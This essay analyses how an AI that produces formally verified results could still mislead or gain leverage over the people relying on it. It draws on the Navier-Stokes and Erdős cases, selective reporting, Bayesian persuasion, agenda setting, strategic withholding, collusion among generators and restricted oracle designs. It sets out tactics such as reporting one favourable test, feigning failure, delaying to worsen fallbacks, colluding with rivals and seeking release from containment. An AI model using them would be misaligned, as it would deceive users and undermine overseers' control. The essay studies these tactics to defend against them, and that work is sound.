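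where f is an external force such as gravity. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", which means that the equations make the speed infinite somewhere after a finite time. The opening paragraph of the announcement says that they can, without mentioning a force. The headline in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) doesn't mention one either.

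OpenAI's theorem, which comes with a proof in Lean, is roughly this:

*For some smooth starting velocity and some smooth force f, no smooth solution lasts forever.*

A reader of the summary could easily take it to mean this:

*For some smooth starting velocity and f = 0, no smooth solution lasts forever.*

The second statement implies the first, because zero is a permitted force. The first does not imply the second, and OpenAI proved only the first. As Howlett (2026), in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports, most experts think of the problem without a force, and the proof needs a contrived one unlike anything in nature. Nine days after the announcement, three mathematicians posted a proof that the blow-up disappears if the force is removed. "The most important problem is unsolved," Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett. (In November another team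 announced an AI-assisted result on the equations. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, nobody outside that team had checked it yet.)

*Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, reports that OpenAI used the collection's formal statement with only technical changes, so OpenAI did not tailor the specification to its proof. The statement is faithful to the Clay Institute's official text, which offers four alternatives, two of which allow a force. The generator could therefore still choose which alternative to prove.

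The written proof also differs slightly from the one that Lean checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that one estimate in OpenAI's paper is stronger than the corresponding estimate in the Lean code. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

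Vague wording can cause similar trouble. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems of Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that it had found existing papers that solved them. Sometimes the problem itself is vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) recounts that the first AI proof for that problem settled one reading of it, but nobody was sure Erdős had meant that one. A day later, GPT-5.2 Pro received the version that forum members had agreed on, and its argument led to a proof of that version too.

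*LeanMarathon* (2026) cites a Google DeepMind finding that only 6.5% of 200 candidate AI solutions to Erdős problems were "meaningfully correct", and presents Lean proofs as the fix. Lean would reject invalid arguments, but it would still accept a valid proof of an unintended reading of the problem.

People at companies and magazines published these summaries, and OpenAI's theorem does satisfy the official wording, so none of these cases is evidence that an AI chose its words to mislead. But an AI that wanted to exaggerate a result could do so in the same way.

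### One good result out of 20

Even an exact summary can mislead if the generator chooses which results to summarise. Suppose an AI proposes a drug that doesn't work and runs 20 independent tests of it. Each test has a 5% chance of looking good by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%.

If the AI runs several tests and reports only one, the report is still truthful. A verifier could confirm that the data are genuine and the statistics correct.

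The omission makes a large difference to what a reader should believe. Suppose a reader initially gives the drug an even chance of working, and thinks a working drug passes such a test 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. One passed test raises the probability that the drug works to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.05), or 94%. But if the AI ran 20 tests and would have reported any success, a working drug was almost certain to produce one, and a useless drug had a 64% chance of doing so. The probability that the drug works is then only 1/(1 + 0.64), or 61%.

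A reader who knows there were 20 tests can demand stronger evidence from each. If a useless drug has only a 0.25% chance of passing any one test, its chance of passing at least one of 20 falls back to about 5%. The reader can't make this correction without the number of tests, which the AI has left out.

The AI can choose which theorem to prove, so it doesn't need luck to get a misleading result. Suppose its program is fast on typical inputs but extremely slow on a few that an attacker could send. The AI can prove a bound on the average running time and describe the program as having "formally verified performance". Users may then wrongly conclude that nobody can overload their server, even though the AI never said so.

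### When silence gives the seller away

Economists have studied when an audience can defeat this kind of selection. In a classic result, due in part to Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981), a sceptical audience can force full disclosure from someone who can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The seller can prove the quality at no cost or stay silent, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect 3, so sellers with a 4 or a 5 would do better to show their proof. Buyers would then expect silent sellers to average 2, so sellers with a 3 would also show theirs. The remaining silent sellers would average 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would show theirs too. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to show proof, and buyers can infer their quality from their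 silence.

A customer who rejects every program that arrives without a proof shows this kind of scepticism by treating a missing proof as evidence against the program. A generator can therefore get its program accepted only by supplying a proof.

The argument fails if buyers don't know whether the seller has any evidence. Let quality now be any number from 0 to 1, all equally likely, and suppose only three sellers in four have proof of it. Sellers with proof will hide any quality below some level t, the price that buyers pay when they hear nothing. Buyers hear nothing from the quarter of sellers without proof, whose average quality is 1/2, and from those who are hiding, whose average is t/2. The price is fair when

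t = (1/4 · 1/2 + 3/4 · t · t/2) / (1/4 + 3/4 · t),

which gives t = 1/3. Sellers with proof of a quality below 1/3 therefore keep it to themselves, and buyers can't distinguish them from sellers who have nothing to show. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyses a more general model in which the audience doesn't know how well informed the sender is, and finds that this uncertainty eliminates truth-telling as an equilibrium.

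People who deal with an AI usually know even less than these buyers. They don't know which theorems the AI tried to prove, and many true statements about programs are too hard for it to prove. An AI that offers no proof that a program resists attack may be hiding a weakness, or may have failed to find a proof. People can ask for either a proof or a working attack, but the AI can pretend to have found neither. They can treat that as evidence of a weakness and reject the program, but they will then reject many good programs too. They also have to think of asking about attacks.

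### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a party that chooses the test can influence the audience's decision even when the audience sees every result and knows exactly how each test works.

In their example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and the prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor designs the investigation but must report its outcome honestly. The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, because each defendant is probably innocent, and convicts only the guilty 30% if the investigation is perfect.

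The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so in 3/7 of cases if the defendant is innocent. Of 100 defendants, it points to the 30 guilty ones and to 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A defendant it points to is therefore guilty with probability 1/2, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The conviction rate is 60%, even though nobody has lied or hidden anything. No other investigation would give a higher rate, since at least half of those convicted must be guilty and only 30 of the defendants are.

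The judge gains nothing from this investigation. The judge reaches the right verdict for 70 defendants, the 30 who are guilty and the 40 who go free, but would also get 70 right by acquitting everyone.

An AI that designs the security test for its own verified program could do the same by choosing a test that every secure program passes and many insecure ones pass too. Publishing the test plan in advance, along with every result, would expose an AI that ran 20 tests and reported one, but it wouldn't help here because the audience already knows the plan and the result. A stricter standard helps. If the judge convicts only when guilt is at least 90% likely, the prosecutor can get at most 30/0.9, or about 33, convictions per 100 defendants. Users can also design the test themselves.

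The example assumes that the prosecutor can find an investigation with exactly the desired error rates. Real tests offer fewer options, which limits the prosecutor's advantage. On the other hand, it also assumes that the judge reasons perfectly, which most people don't.

### How well AI persuades people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters.

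In another experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a conversation about something else. Professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI seems to be more persuasive than debaters because it provides more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over specially coached debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

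Accuracy mattered much less. True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were hardly more likely to feel that a partner had made things up when more of its claims were false. This is a correlation, and nobody tested an AI restricted to true statements. But it suggests that such an AI would lose little influence if it had plenty of true statements to choose from.

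### Explanations of right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to explaining a technical result than to persuading someone about immigration policy. They gave 308 people factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with an AI's answer. Some answers were wrong, and some came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

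| What came with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The explanations made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. When the AI was wrong and gave no sources, people's stated likelihood of asking a follow-up question also fell, from 65% without an explanation to 28% with one. Kim and colleagues kept only questions that most people in a pilot study had answered incorrectly, so the low scores don't represent everyday use.

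*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found a better effect with questions from the LSAT, an American law school admission test. When people saw an explanation written by a language model, they accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% when they saw only the answer. With explanations, they got 72.5% of the questions right. These figures imply that the AI alone was right 60% of the time, so people with explanations did better than if they had copied its answers.

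One plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT reader can check an argument against the text of the question, whereas few people know the population of Brazil. If so, an explanation of a verified result is safest when it refers to things the reader can check. Even in the LSAT experiment, people missed more than half of the AI's errors.

No published study appears to have tested how people respond to explanations of formally verified outputs. In the experiments above, the AI's answer could be wrong. When a result is verified, the formal statement is true, so any mistake would be in what people infer from it. People might trust the accompanying prose more because the result is called "verified", or they might ask what the verifier checked. Researchers could test this by giving people a verified theorem with an exaggerated summary and asking them what follows from the theorem.

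### Withholding the explanation or restricting its form

People who wrote the formal statement themselves already know what a proof of it means, so they lose little by discarding everything the AI adds. People who don't understand the statement need an explanation from somewhere, and without one from the AI they may rely on a press release or another AI. Withholding good explanations also does harm. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, withholding explanations reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 5 percentage points, but it reduced agreement with right answers by 11.

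As a compromise, a fixed template could require the exact statement of a theorem, every assumption, and the parts of the original problem that remain open. A line reading "external force: required" would have supplied what OpenAI's opening summary left out. For experiments, the template could require the number of tests and all their results. People would have to take these from a log that the AI can't edit, because otherwise the AI could leave tests out of the template too.

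A template also limits how much the AI can convey. Ten yes-or-no fields carry at most 10 bits, while a page of free text can carry thousands. Shorter text is probably also less persuasive, though the restricted AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment still did as well as coached debaters. But a template, like a specification, covers only what its designers thought to include.

### An independent translation

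A second translator who has not seen the AI's summary can explain the formal statement in ordinary language, and people can then compare the explanation with the summary. The translator should work from the formal statement alone, ignoring comments and lemma names, which can suggest a stronger result than the one formally stated.

Translating a formal proof back into prose has already helped mathematicians fix an error in a written proof. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes how they used ChatGPT to draft an argument and Aristotle, a theorem-proving system, to formalise it. They later noticed that a function in the draft could give the same output for different inputs, which broke the argument, even though Lean had accepted the formal proof. When they translated the formal proof back into prose, they found that Aristotle had defined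 the function differently, and they adopted that definition in the paper.

Errors in formal statements can be small and technical. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) describes a contest problem whose Lean version included three extra assumptions that certain expressions were not zero. A proof of that version does not cover the cases where any of those expressions is zero, which the original problem includes. A careful translator would list all three assumptions.

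In the *Formal Conjectures* project, experts in both Lean and the relevant mathematics review every contribution, and AI tools compare the formal statements with their sources. The project has corrected 291 unfaithful statements. An audit of 100 statements from one release still found 14 that didn't match the intended problem, although only three of them weakened the claim.

As with rewriting a proof, the translator should be a human or a different model, not a copy of the generator. Even a perfect translation doesn't explain why a result matters. Readers would learn from it that OpenAI's theorem allows a force, but they would still need someone like Silvestre to explain that specialists care most about the case without one. A translation also can't reveal what the AI left out, such as a theorem it proved but didn't report.

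### An opposing explainer

People can assign a second party to find what the first explanation omits. In the example with quality between 0 and 1, a rival who wants a low price and has proof of the low qualities that the seller hides would reveal them. The three mathematicians who showed that OpenAI's blow-up needs its force played a similar role, whatever their motives.

Adding a party doesn't always help, though. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied audiences with several informed senders. If disclosing evidence is costly, each sender may disclose less because another might do it instead, and the audience can end up worse informed than with a single sender. This could apply to AI systems if producing each proof takes a lot of computation. Kartik and colleagues did not find this problem when hiding or falsifying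 information was costly instead.

The opponent also needs access to the generator's failed tests and unpublished theorems, and it must not share the generator's aims. If an audience responds to the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest, the side that writes more could win even with the weaker case. Giving both sides the same short length limit would reduce that advantage.

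Delay may also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, a median of 10 months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. An explanation may therefore have less influence on a decision that people make long after hearing it, though they may also have forgotten the useful parts. According to Port, in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, the Clay Institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and then gained mathematicians' acceptance over two years. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute defends this "unhurried" process and says its rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding. Someone who needs a security fix today can't wait two years and would have to rely on the other remedies.

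## The power of whoever proposes the options

A customer who sees through every misleading explanation can still end up with a poor program, because the generator decides which programs to offer. This makes the generator an *agenda setter*, a party that proposes an option others can only accept or reject.

### A budget of 80 for a voter who wants 50

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) analysed referendums on public spending, such as those that set school budgets in several American states. An official proposes a budget and residents vote on it. If they reject it, spending reverts to a fallback set by law, which may be last year's budget or zero. The official knows what voters want and seeks the largest budget that will pass.

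Suppose a single voter decides the outcome. The voter's ideal budget is 50, the fallback is 20, and the voter dislikes a budget more the further it is from 50 in either direction. The fallback misses the ideal by 30, so the voter accepts anything up to 80, and the official proposes 80. For an ideal m and a lower fallback f, the highest acceptable proposal is

m + (m − f) = 2m − f.

The official has hidden nothing and told no lies, but the voter gains nothing from the vote, because 80 is as far from 50 as 20 is.

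A worse fallback gives the official more power. If the fallback were 0 instead of 20, the voter would accept 100, and if it were 40, the voter would accept no more than 60. Romer and Rosenthal prove a similar result for whole electorates. They also give the example of replacing an old bridge. The best size for the new bridge doesn't depend on how bad the old one is, but the amount of spending that voters will approve does. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a sum so large that they would all have preferred to spend less.

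People who ask an AI for help often have a poor fallback, which may be why they asked. Suppose criminals are exploiting a flaw in a company's servers, and every day offline costs £1 million. The company would accept almost any verified repair, even if the AI had also found a much better one. The AI could offer a repair that only it can maintain. The company might fully understand this and still accept, because the repair only has to be better than no repair.

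Romer and Rosenthal assume that the official can't change the fallback, but an AI might be able to. If a hospital dismisses its programmers because an AI now writes its software, its fallback might drop from 40 to 10, which raises the highest acceptable proposal from 60 to 90. An accepted program also becomes the new fallback. Once a program at 80 is in use, an AI that is content with it can report that it has found no improvement.

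These results come from a mathematical model. Romer and Rosenthal suggested testing it in Oregon, where a school district's fallback depended on its finances in 1916. They were still preparing the test when they published. The same year, *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reported that someone who controls only the agenda can apparently control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that nobody yet knew how wide that range of circumstances was.

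### Rejecting proposals that are better than nothing

A customer can do better by committing in advance to reject some useful proposals. In *A Model of Delegated Project Choice*, Armstrong and Vickers (2010) studied a decision-maker who can check the proposed project but doesn't know what else was available. Their example was a regulator who sees the merger a company proposes but not the others it could have proposed.

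An earlier version of the paper, Armstrong and Vickers (2008), contains an example that also works for an AI. Suppose the AI has found two programs, each equally likely to be good or mediocre. A good program is worth 100 to the customer and 50 to the AI, while a mediocre one is worth 10 to the customer and 90 to the AI. If the customer accepts anything better than nothing, the AI offers a mediocre program whenever it has one, which is 75% of the time, and the customer gets 32.5 on average. If the customer accepts only good programs, the AI offers a good one whenever it has one, and the customer's average rises to 75.

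The strict rule leaves the customer with nothing when both programs are mediocre. Accepting a mediocre program half the time raises the customer's average slightly, to 76.25. An AI with one program of each kind still offers the good one, because it expects 50 from offering that and 45 from offering the mediocre one.

In the general model, a proposal is worth v to the customer and u to the AI. When the customer cares only about v, the best fixed rule accepts a proposal if v is at least r(u), a threshold that rises with u. The customer loses little by rejecting a proposal that is barely better than nothing, and doing so may lead the AI to offer something much better. The proposals worth most to the AI have to meet the highest standard, because the AI would choose them over alternatives that are better for the customer.

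The threshold also rises with the number of options the AI is likely to have. Suppose u is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, v is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the number of options follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts) with mean μ. Then

r(u) = μu / (4 + μu).

For the options the AI likes most (u = 1), the threshold is 0.33 if the AI has two options on average and 0.93 if it has 50. A customer facing an AI with a vast number of options should accept only proposals close to the best possible value.

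### A guarantee of half the best value

Kleinberg and Kleinberg (2018), in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search*, compared what a customer gets from such an agent with what the customer could get by searching directly. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) calls the loss from delegating the "delegation gap". In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's main model, the agent draws n candidates at random and submits one. The customer can see what that candidate is worth to them but never sees the others. If the customer sets a suitable minimum value θ, they get, on average, at least half of what the best of the n candidates would be worth.

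For values that vary continuously, θ is the number that the best candidate exceeds exactly half the time. If any candidate exceeds θ, the agent submits one that does, because it gets nothing from a rejection. This alone gives the customer an average of at least θ/2.

The customer also gets part of the value above θ. Let e_i be the amount by which candidate i exceeds θ, or zero if it doesn't. If candidate i is the only acceptable one, the agent has to submit it, and the customer gets all of e_i. The other candidates all fall short at least half the time, whatever candidate i is worth. The customer's average is therefore at least

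½ (θ + Σ E[e_i]),

where E stands for the average and the sum runs over all n candidates. The best candidate is never worth more than θ plus the sum of the e_i, so the customer gets at least half of its average value.

The customer doesn't need to know which candidates the agent prefers. If those preferences are unrelated to the customer's, a suitable threshold guarantees about 63% of the best candidate's average value. If the customer can also see what each proposal is worth to the agent, a more complicated rule guarantees close to 74.5% when n is large.

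### A generator far more capable than its checker

To set θ, the customer has to know how many candidates the AI considered and how their values are distributed. Suppose one candidate in 100 is worth more than 10, one in 10,000 is worth more than 100, and so on. A customer who believes the AI considered 10 candidates sets θ at about 3.9. If it considered a million, the best is worth about 1,800 on average, but the AI can submit one worth barely more than 3.9.

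With the correct count, the customer would have set θ at about 1,200. But if the AI really had considered only 10 candidates, the chance of any meeting this standard would be about seven in a million. A customer who doesn't know the AI's abilities therefore risks either accepting a tiny fraction of what it could provide or getting nothing.

A highly capable AI can also design a candidate instead of drawing candidates at random. It can make one that just meets the standard and serves its own aims as well as possible. The customer then gets little more than θ, because the guarantee of a share of the value above θ relied on the AI sometimes having only one acceptable candidate. An AI that can design candidates this way has about as much power as the official who can propose any budget.

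Both models also assume that the customer can see what a proposal is worth. This is realistic for a method of multiplying matrices if the customer cares only about the number of multiplications, which anyone can count, but it is unrealistic for most programs. For example, requiring a sorting program to be faster does not stop it from leaking data. Kleinberg and Kleinberg also assume that no candidate is worse than nothing, but a sorting program that leaks data can be. Their guarantee covers only the value that the customer can measure, and hidden harm could outweigh that value.

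Finally, the customer has to keep to the rule after the AI fails to meet it. Even if a computer applies a fixed specification, the people who wrote the specification can still relax it.

### Silence as a proposal

A generator can also fail to answer, delay its answer or solve only some of the problems it receives. In the models above, the AI always prefers an accepted proposal to none. If it would rather see the customer fail, no acceptance rule can make it reveal a solution.

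Even an AI that wants the customer to accept something can gain by hiding what it has found. Suppose it has found program A, which is worth 50 to it, and program B, which is worth 90. The customer prefers A and at first allows only programs like A. The AI claims to have found nothing. This is plausible, so the next day the customer allows B as well. If a one-day delay reduces the value of a payoff to the AI by 5%, waiting for B is worth 85.5 to it, compared with 50 for proposing A immediately.

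Li (2023), in *Full Discretion is Inevitable*, proves that a customer who can't commit to future rules will allow everything from the start if the AI is patient enough. If the customer is going to give in tomorrow, the AI will wait, so today's restriction only causes a day's delay. If the customer holds out for longer, the AI's continued silence makes it look increasingly likely that it has nothing to propose within the rules, until giving in seems better than waiting. The same problem arises if people impose random constraints on an answer and loosen them after a refusal.

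A customer who can commit to a schedule can do much better by conceding slowly. In the example, the AI will offer A immediately if the customer won't allow B for at least 12 days. But if the AI values a payoff one day later at 99.9% of the same payoff now, the customer has to make it wait 588 days. Li shows that slow concessions can bring the customer's payoff close to the best possible, but only if the customer is patient enough, which a company whose servers are offline is not.

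Li's result also depends on the order of moves. In another model that Li cites, the agent makes a proposal in each round and the other side accepts or rejects it. Under some conditions, the responding side can then do as well as if it could commit. Some AIs may also not be patient. A system that keeps no memory between requests and cares only about the current one gains nothing by waiting, although many copies with a shared long-term aim could behave like one patient agent.

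Delay can also make the fallback worse. An AI that finds a repair on Monday could hold it back until Friday, when the company is desperate enough to accept worse terms. And an AI that answers only some questions can influence which technologies people develop. For example, it could solve problems that help attackers break into computers while claiming to be stuck on those that help defenders.

Deliberate failures are hard to tell from real ones. OpenAI's October manuscripts covered fewer than a tenth of the problems it had given its model. That ratio is unsurprising for difficult open problems, but a model that withheld some of its solutions could produce the same ratio.

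People can test for withholding by secretly including problems whose answers they already know. For example, they could multiply two large prime numbers and ask the AI to find the factors. If it fails on a number no harder than ones it has factored before, they have reason to suspect it is withholding. However, the AI may recognise such tests and answer them honestly. People also have no comparable test for a theorem that nobody has proved, because they don't know how hard the proof is to find.

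### Asking for several options

If a customer knows that the AI has found exactly two programs, the customer can demand both and choose the better one. Armstrong and Vickers point out that this fails if the customer doesn't know the number or if the agent can fabricate extra options. An AI can easily fabricate programs by renaming a few variables or adding a pointless step, so a customer who demands five programs may get five versions of the same one. The customer would need a formal definition of "different", and the AI could then look for programs that differ only in the ways the definition counts.

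An AI also has no reason to include an option that the customer would choose over its own favourite. Guo and Shmaya (2022), in *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice*, address this without requiring the customer to know how likely each option is. They aim to minimize the customer's largest possible *regret*, which is the difference between the value of the best available option and what the customer gets on average.

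Suppose option X is worth 50 to the customer and 100 to the AI, while option Y is worth 100 to the customer and nothing to the AI. The customer sees only X. Accepting it means a regret of 50 if the AI also had Y, and rejecting it means a regret of 50 if X was all the AI had. The customer could instead commit to tossing a coin, accepting X half the time if the AI offers it alone, and taking X or Y with equal probability if the AI offers both. The AI then gets X equally often in both cases, so it loses nothing by including Y, and the customer's regret is 25 either way.

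When options are worth between 0 and 100, this approach reduces the worst-case regret from 50 to 25. Letting the AI offer more than two options doesn't reduce it further. The customer must be able to see what each option is worth, and must sometimes take X even though the better option Y is available. A person might refuse to do that, though software could enforce the coin toss. Armstrong and Vickers doubted that anyone could commit to a random rule in practice.

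### Rival generators

Competition between proposers would help the voter who faces a budget of 80. If a rival can offer 70, the official has to offer something closer to 50, and with enough competition the voter gets 50. This works if each proposer wants the voter to choose its own proposal, or if one wants a higher budget than the voter does and the other wants a lower one. If both only want the largest possible budget, neither gains by undercutting the other, and both propose 80. Two copies of the same AI could therefore fail to compete even without communicating.

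Generators that do want to win could coordinate over repeated rounds. Suppose each one earns its proposal minus 20 if the customer chooses it, and nothing otherwise. The customer tosses a coin between equally good proposals. Competition leads both generators to offer 50, so each earns 15 per round on average. If both offer 80 instead, each earns 30. A generator that offers 79 wins that round and earns 59, but its rival can punish it by offering 50 in every later round. Each generator does better by keeping to 80 if it values a payoff in the next round at more than about 66% of the same payoff now.

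The generators don't need to talk to each other for this to work, because a generator that loses a round can tell that the other has undercut it. People can make coordination harder by using generators from different companies, hiding the results of earlier rounds and preventing the generators from reading each other's outputs. Even then, generators with similar training might arrive at the same strategy independently.

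A rival also makes withholding solutions less effective, because a generator that claims to be stuck gains nothing if another one supplies a solution. This only works if the rival can solve the problem. If one AI is far ahead of the others, a weaker AI can still help by improving the fallback. If the best program from a weaker, trusted system is worth as much to the customer as a budget of 40 is to the voter, the stronger AI can get at most the equivalent of a budget of 60 accepted.

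### Improving the fallback

In the voter example, each point the fallback rises towards 50 lowers the highest acceptable proposal by one point. Romer and Rosenthal therefore argue that voters may be better off if officials can raise some taxes without voter approval, since a no vote then won't result in a disastrous budget of zero. For the same reason, they warn that making American government agencies justify their whole budget from zero could give those agencies more power.

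Someone who relies on an AI can improve the fallback by keeping the old system running, employing people who can repair it and asking for a replacement well before one is urgently needed. Unlike the threshold rules, this doesn't require an estimate of how many options the AI has. It also makes a strict rule easier to keep, because rejecting a proposal does less harm when the fallback is better.

Maintaining a fallback costs money even if nobody uses it, and some problems, such as an untreatable disease, may have no good fallback. A fallback also helps only if people can tell which option is better. A company may choose a new program over a safe old one without knowing that the new one leaks its data.

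## Restricting what the AI may answer

A generator that proposes whole programs can choose from a vast number of them. People can remove most of that choice by letting the AI only answer questions and by limiting the answers it can give. Researchers call an AI restricted this way an *oracle*. Oracle designers have to trade usefulness for safety, because each restriction also reduces what people can get from the AI.

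### A proof that nobody reads

Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* arrives at the strictest format through an unfinished dialogue. Alice thinks an AI that only answers questions would be safe. She puts it in a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link, but Bob replies that it could still manipulate whoever reads its answers. She then limits the answers to a few bits and fixes when they arrive. When she suggests asking which of two policies is better, Bob objects that nobody could trust the AI's choice.

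Finally, Alice lets the AI submit only proofs of theorems that people have chosen in advance. The proofs must be in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a standard system of axioms for mathematics. A verifier outputs 1 or 0, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this system "might actually work".

Fixing the time of the answer prevents the AI from sending information through its timing. If it could answer at any second within an hour, it would have 3,600 times to choose from, and its timing could carry almost 12 bits on top of the one-bit answer. Choosing the theorem in advance stops the AI from deciding what to prove, and destroying the proof stops any message in it from reaching a reader.

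If the verifier is sound, a 1 means that the theorem has a proof. A 0 may mean that the theorem is false, that the AI failed to find a proof, or that it is withholding one. *Super intelligent AIs that don’t require alignment* describes a variant that limits withholding. The AI may submit either a proof or a disproof, and people shut it down if it gives up on more than 1% of questions. An AI that could settle all of 1,000 questions can still pretend to fail on up to 10 of them, which it can choose in about 2.7 × 10^23 ways. Its choice can convey 78 bits of information, compared with 1,000 if it could give up as often as it liked. But the rule limits people to questions that they expect the AI to settle. The model behind OpenAI's October manuscripts would have broken the rule almost immediately, because the manuscripts covered fewer than a tenth of its problems.

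A related page, *relevant limited ai*, describes an oracle that never sees the verifier's code. This makes it harder for the oracle to write a proof that exploits a bug, as the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture did in Lean. However, a secret verifier can't benefit from the public scrutiny that exposed that bug.

### What people can do with one bit

Bob then tells Alice that her oracle is useless, because he wants an AI that could help prevent a catastrophe caused by other AIs. He accepts that the oracle might advance some fields of mathematics by decades. But he thinks it would advance his own field, AI research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, by only a week or a month, because most of the work there is thinking up theorems rather than proving them. Alice suggests that the AI could propose theorems too. Bob answers that this would again give it a rich output channel,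 and a way to influence how people design future AIs.

Alice's example of a useful question is whether the Riemann hypothesis has a proof. If Claude had been a provability oracle, people would have received a single 1 in November 2026 instead of a proof. They could have used the theorem but not studied or extended the method behind it.

The format also covers far more than mathematical theorems. A commenter on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* notes that such an oracle is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a good SAT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of "true" and "false" to a list of variables meets a given set of conditions. Every problem whose solutions are quick to check can take this form. Suppose a hospital wants to know if it can cover all its shifts without anyone working two nights in a row. A rota that does this proves that it can. The verifier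 checks the rota, outputs 1 and deletes it.

The hospital would then know that a suitable rota exists, but not what it is. People can recover a whole solution by asking about it piece by piece, but reading out a 10-kilobyte program at one bit per hour would take nine years.

For some decisions, one bit is enough if people word the question carefully. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new program can crash. If it asks for an input that causes a crash, a hostile AI can answer 0 even when one exists, and the company will release a faulty program. If the company instead asks for a proof that no input causes a crash, the AI can only withhold the proof, which delays the release. People should therefore ask the AI to prove whatever they need to know before they take a risk.

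Yudkowsky concludes that people should state in advance how they would use a restricted AI, because concrete uses tend to be either unsafe or not very useful. For example, an oracle that writes the code for a powerful autonomous AI is no safer to build than that AI. According to the page *relevant limited ai*, finding a limited AI that is both much safer and useful enough to prevent a catastrophe is an open problem. The company with the new program doesn't need to solve that problem, so Bob's verdict is too harsh for ordinary uses.

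### Choosing from a list

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to safely get more than one bit from an oracle. They assume that the AI is arbitrarily intelligent and wants to escape from its computer, and that at least one message would get people to release it.

A *low-bandwidth oracle* can only pick an answer from a list that people have written. With N answers on the list, it sends at most log2 N bits, or 5 bits for a list of 32. The people writing the list leave out any answer that might lead to the oracle's release. If they want to allow general messages, they estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit only shorter ones.

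Suppose the list names N companies and people want to know whose shares will do best over the next week. They act on the oracle's answer, wait a week and pay it

R = (N − r) / (N − 1),

where r is the rank of the company it chose. With five companies, the oracle earns 1 for the best, 0.75 for the second best and 0 for the worst.

The low-bandwidth oracle doesn't need a formal specification. If its list contains research projects, people can fund the one it picks and another picked at random, then reward the oracle by how much better its project seems to them. A provability oracle couldn't answer a question like which project to fund. But when people act on the low-bandwidth oracle's answer, no verifier has confirmed it.

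An answer can also make itself true. Suppose an oracle is asked which of two companies' shares will rise more. If it said nothing, A's would rise by 3% and B's by 2%, but investors push up whichever company it names by another 5 points. The oracle then earns the full reward for naming either company, so it can still choose between them. If its answer adds only half a point, it earns the full reward only by naming A. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking questions for which the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks.

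They also require that the oracle maximize only the reward for its next answer. Otherwise it could give a series of answers that are dangerous only in combination. The same problem arises with several oracles. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits but need one of 1,024 possible answers, so they ask two oracles for 5 bits each. The combined 10-bit message may be dangerous, and both oracles would gain if it led to their release. People can prevent this by checking and rewarding the first half before they ask for the second, but this doesn't work for the many answers that make no sense until they are complete.

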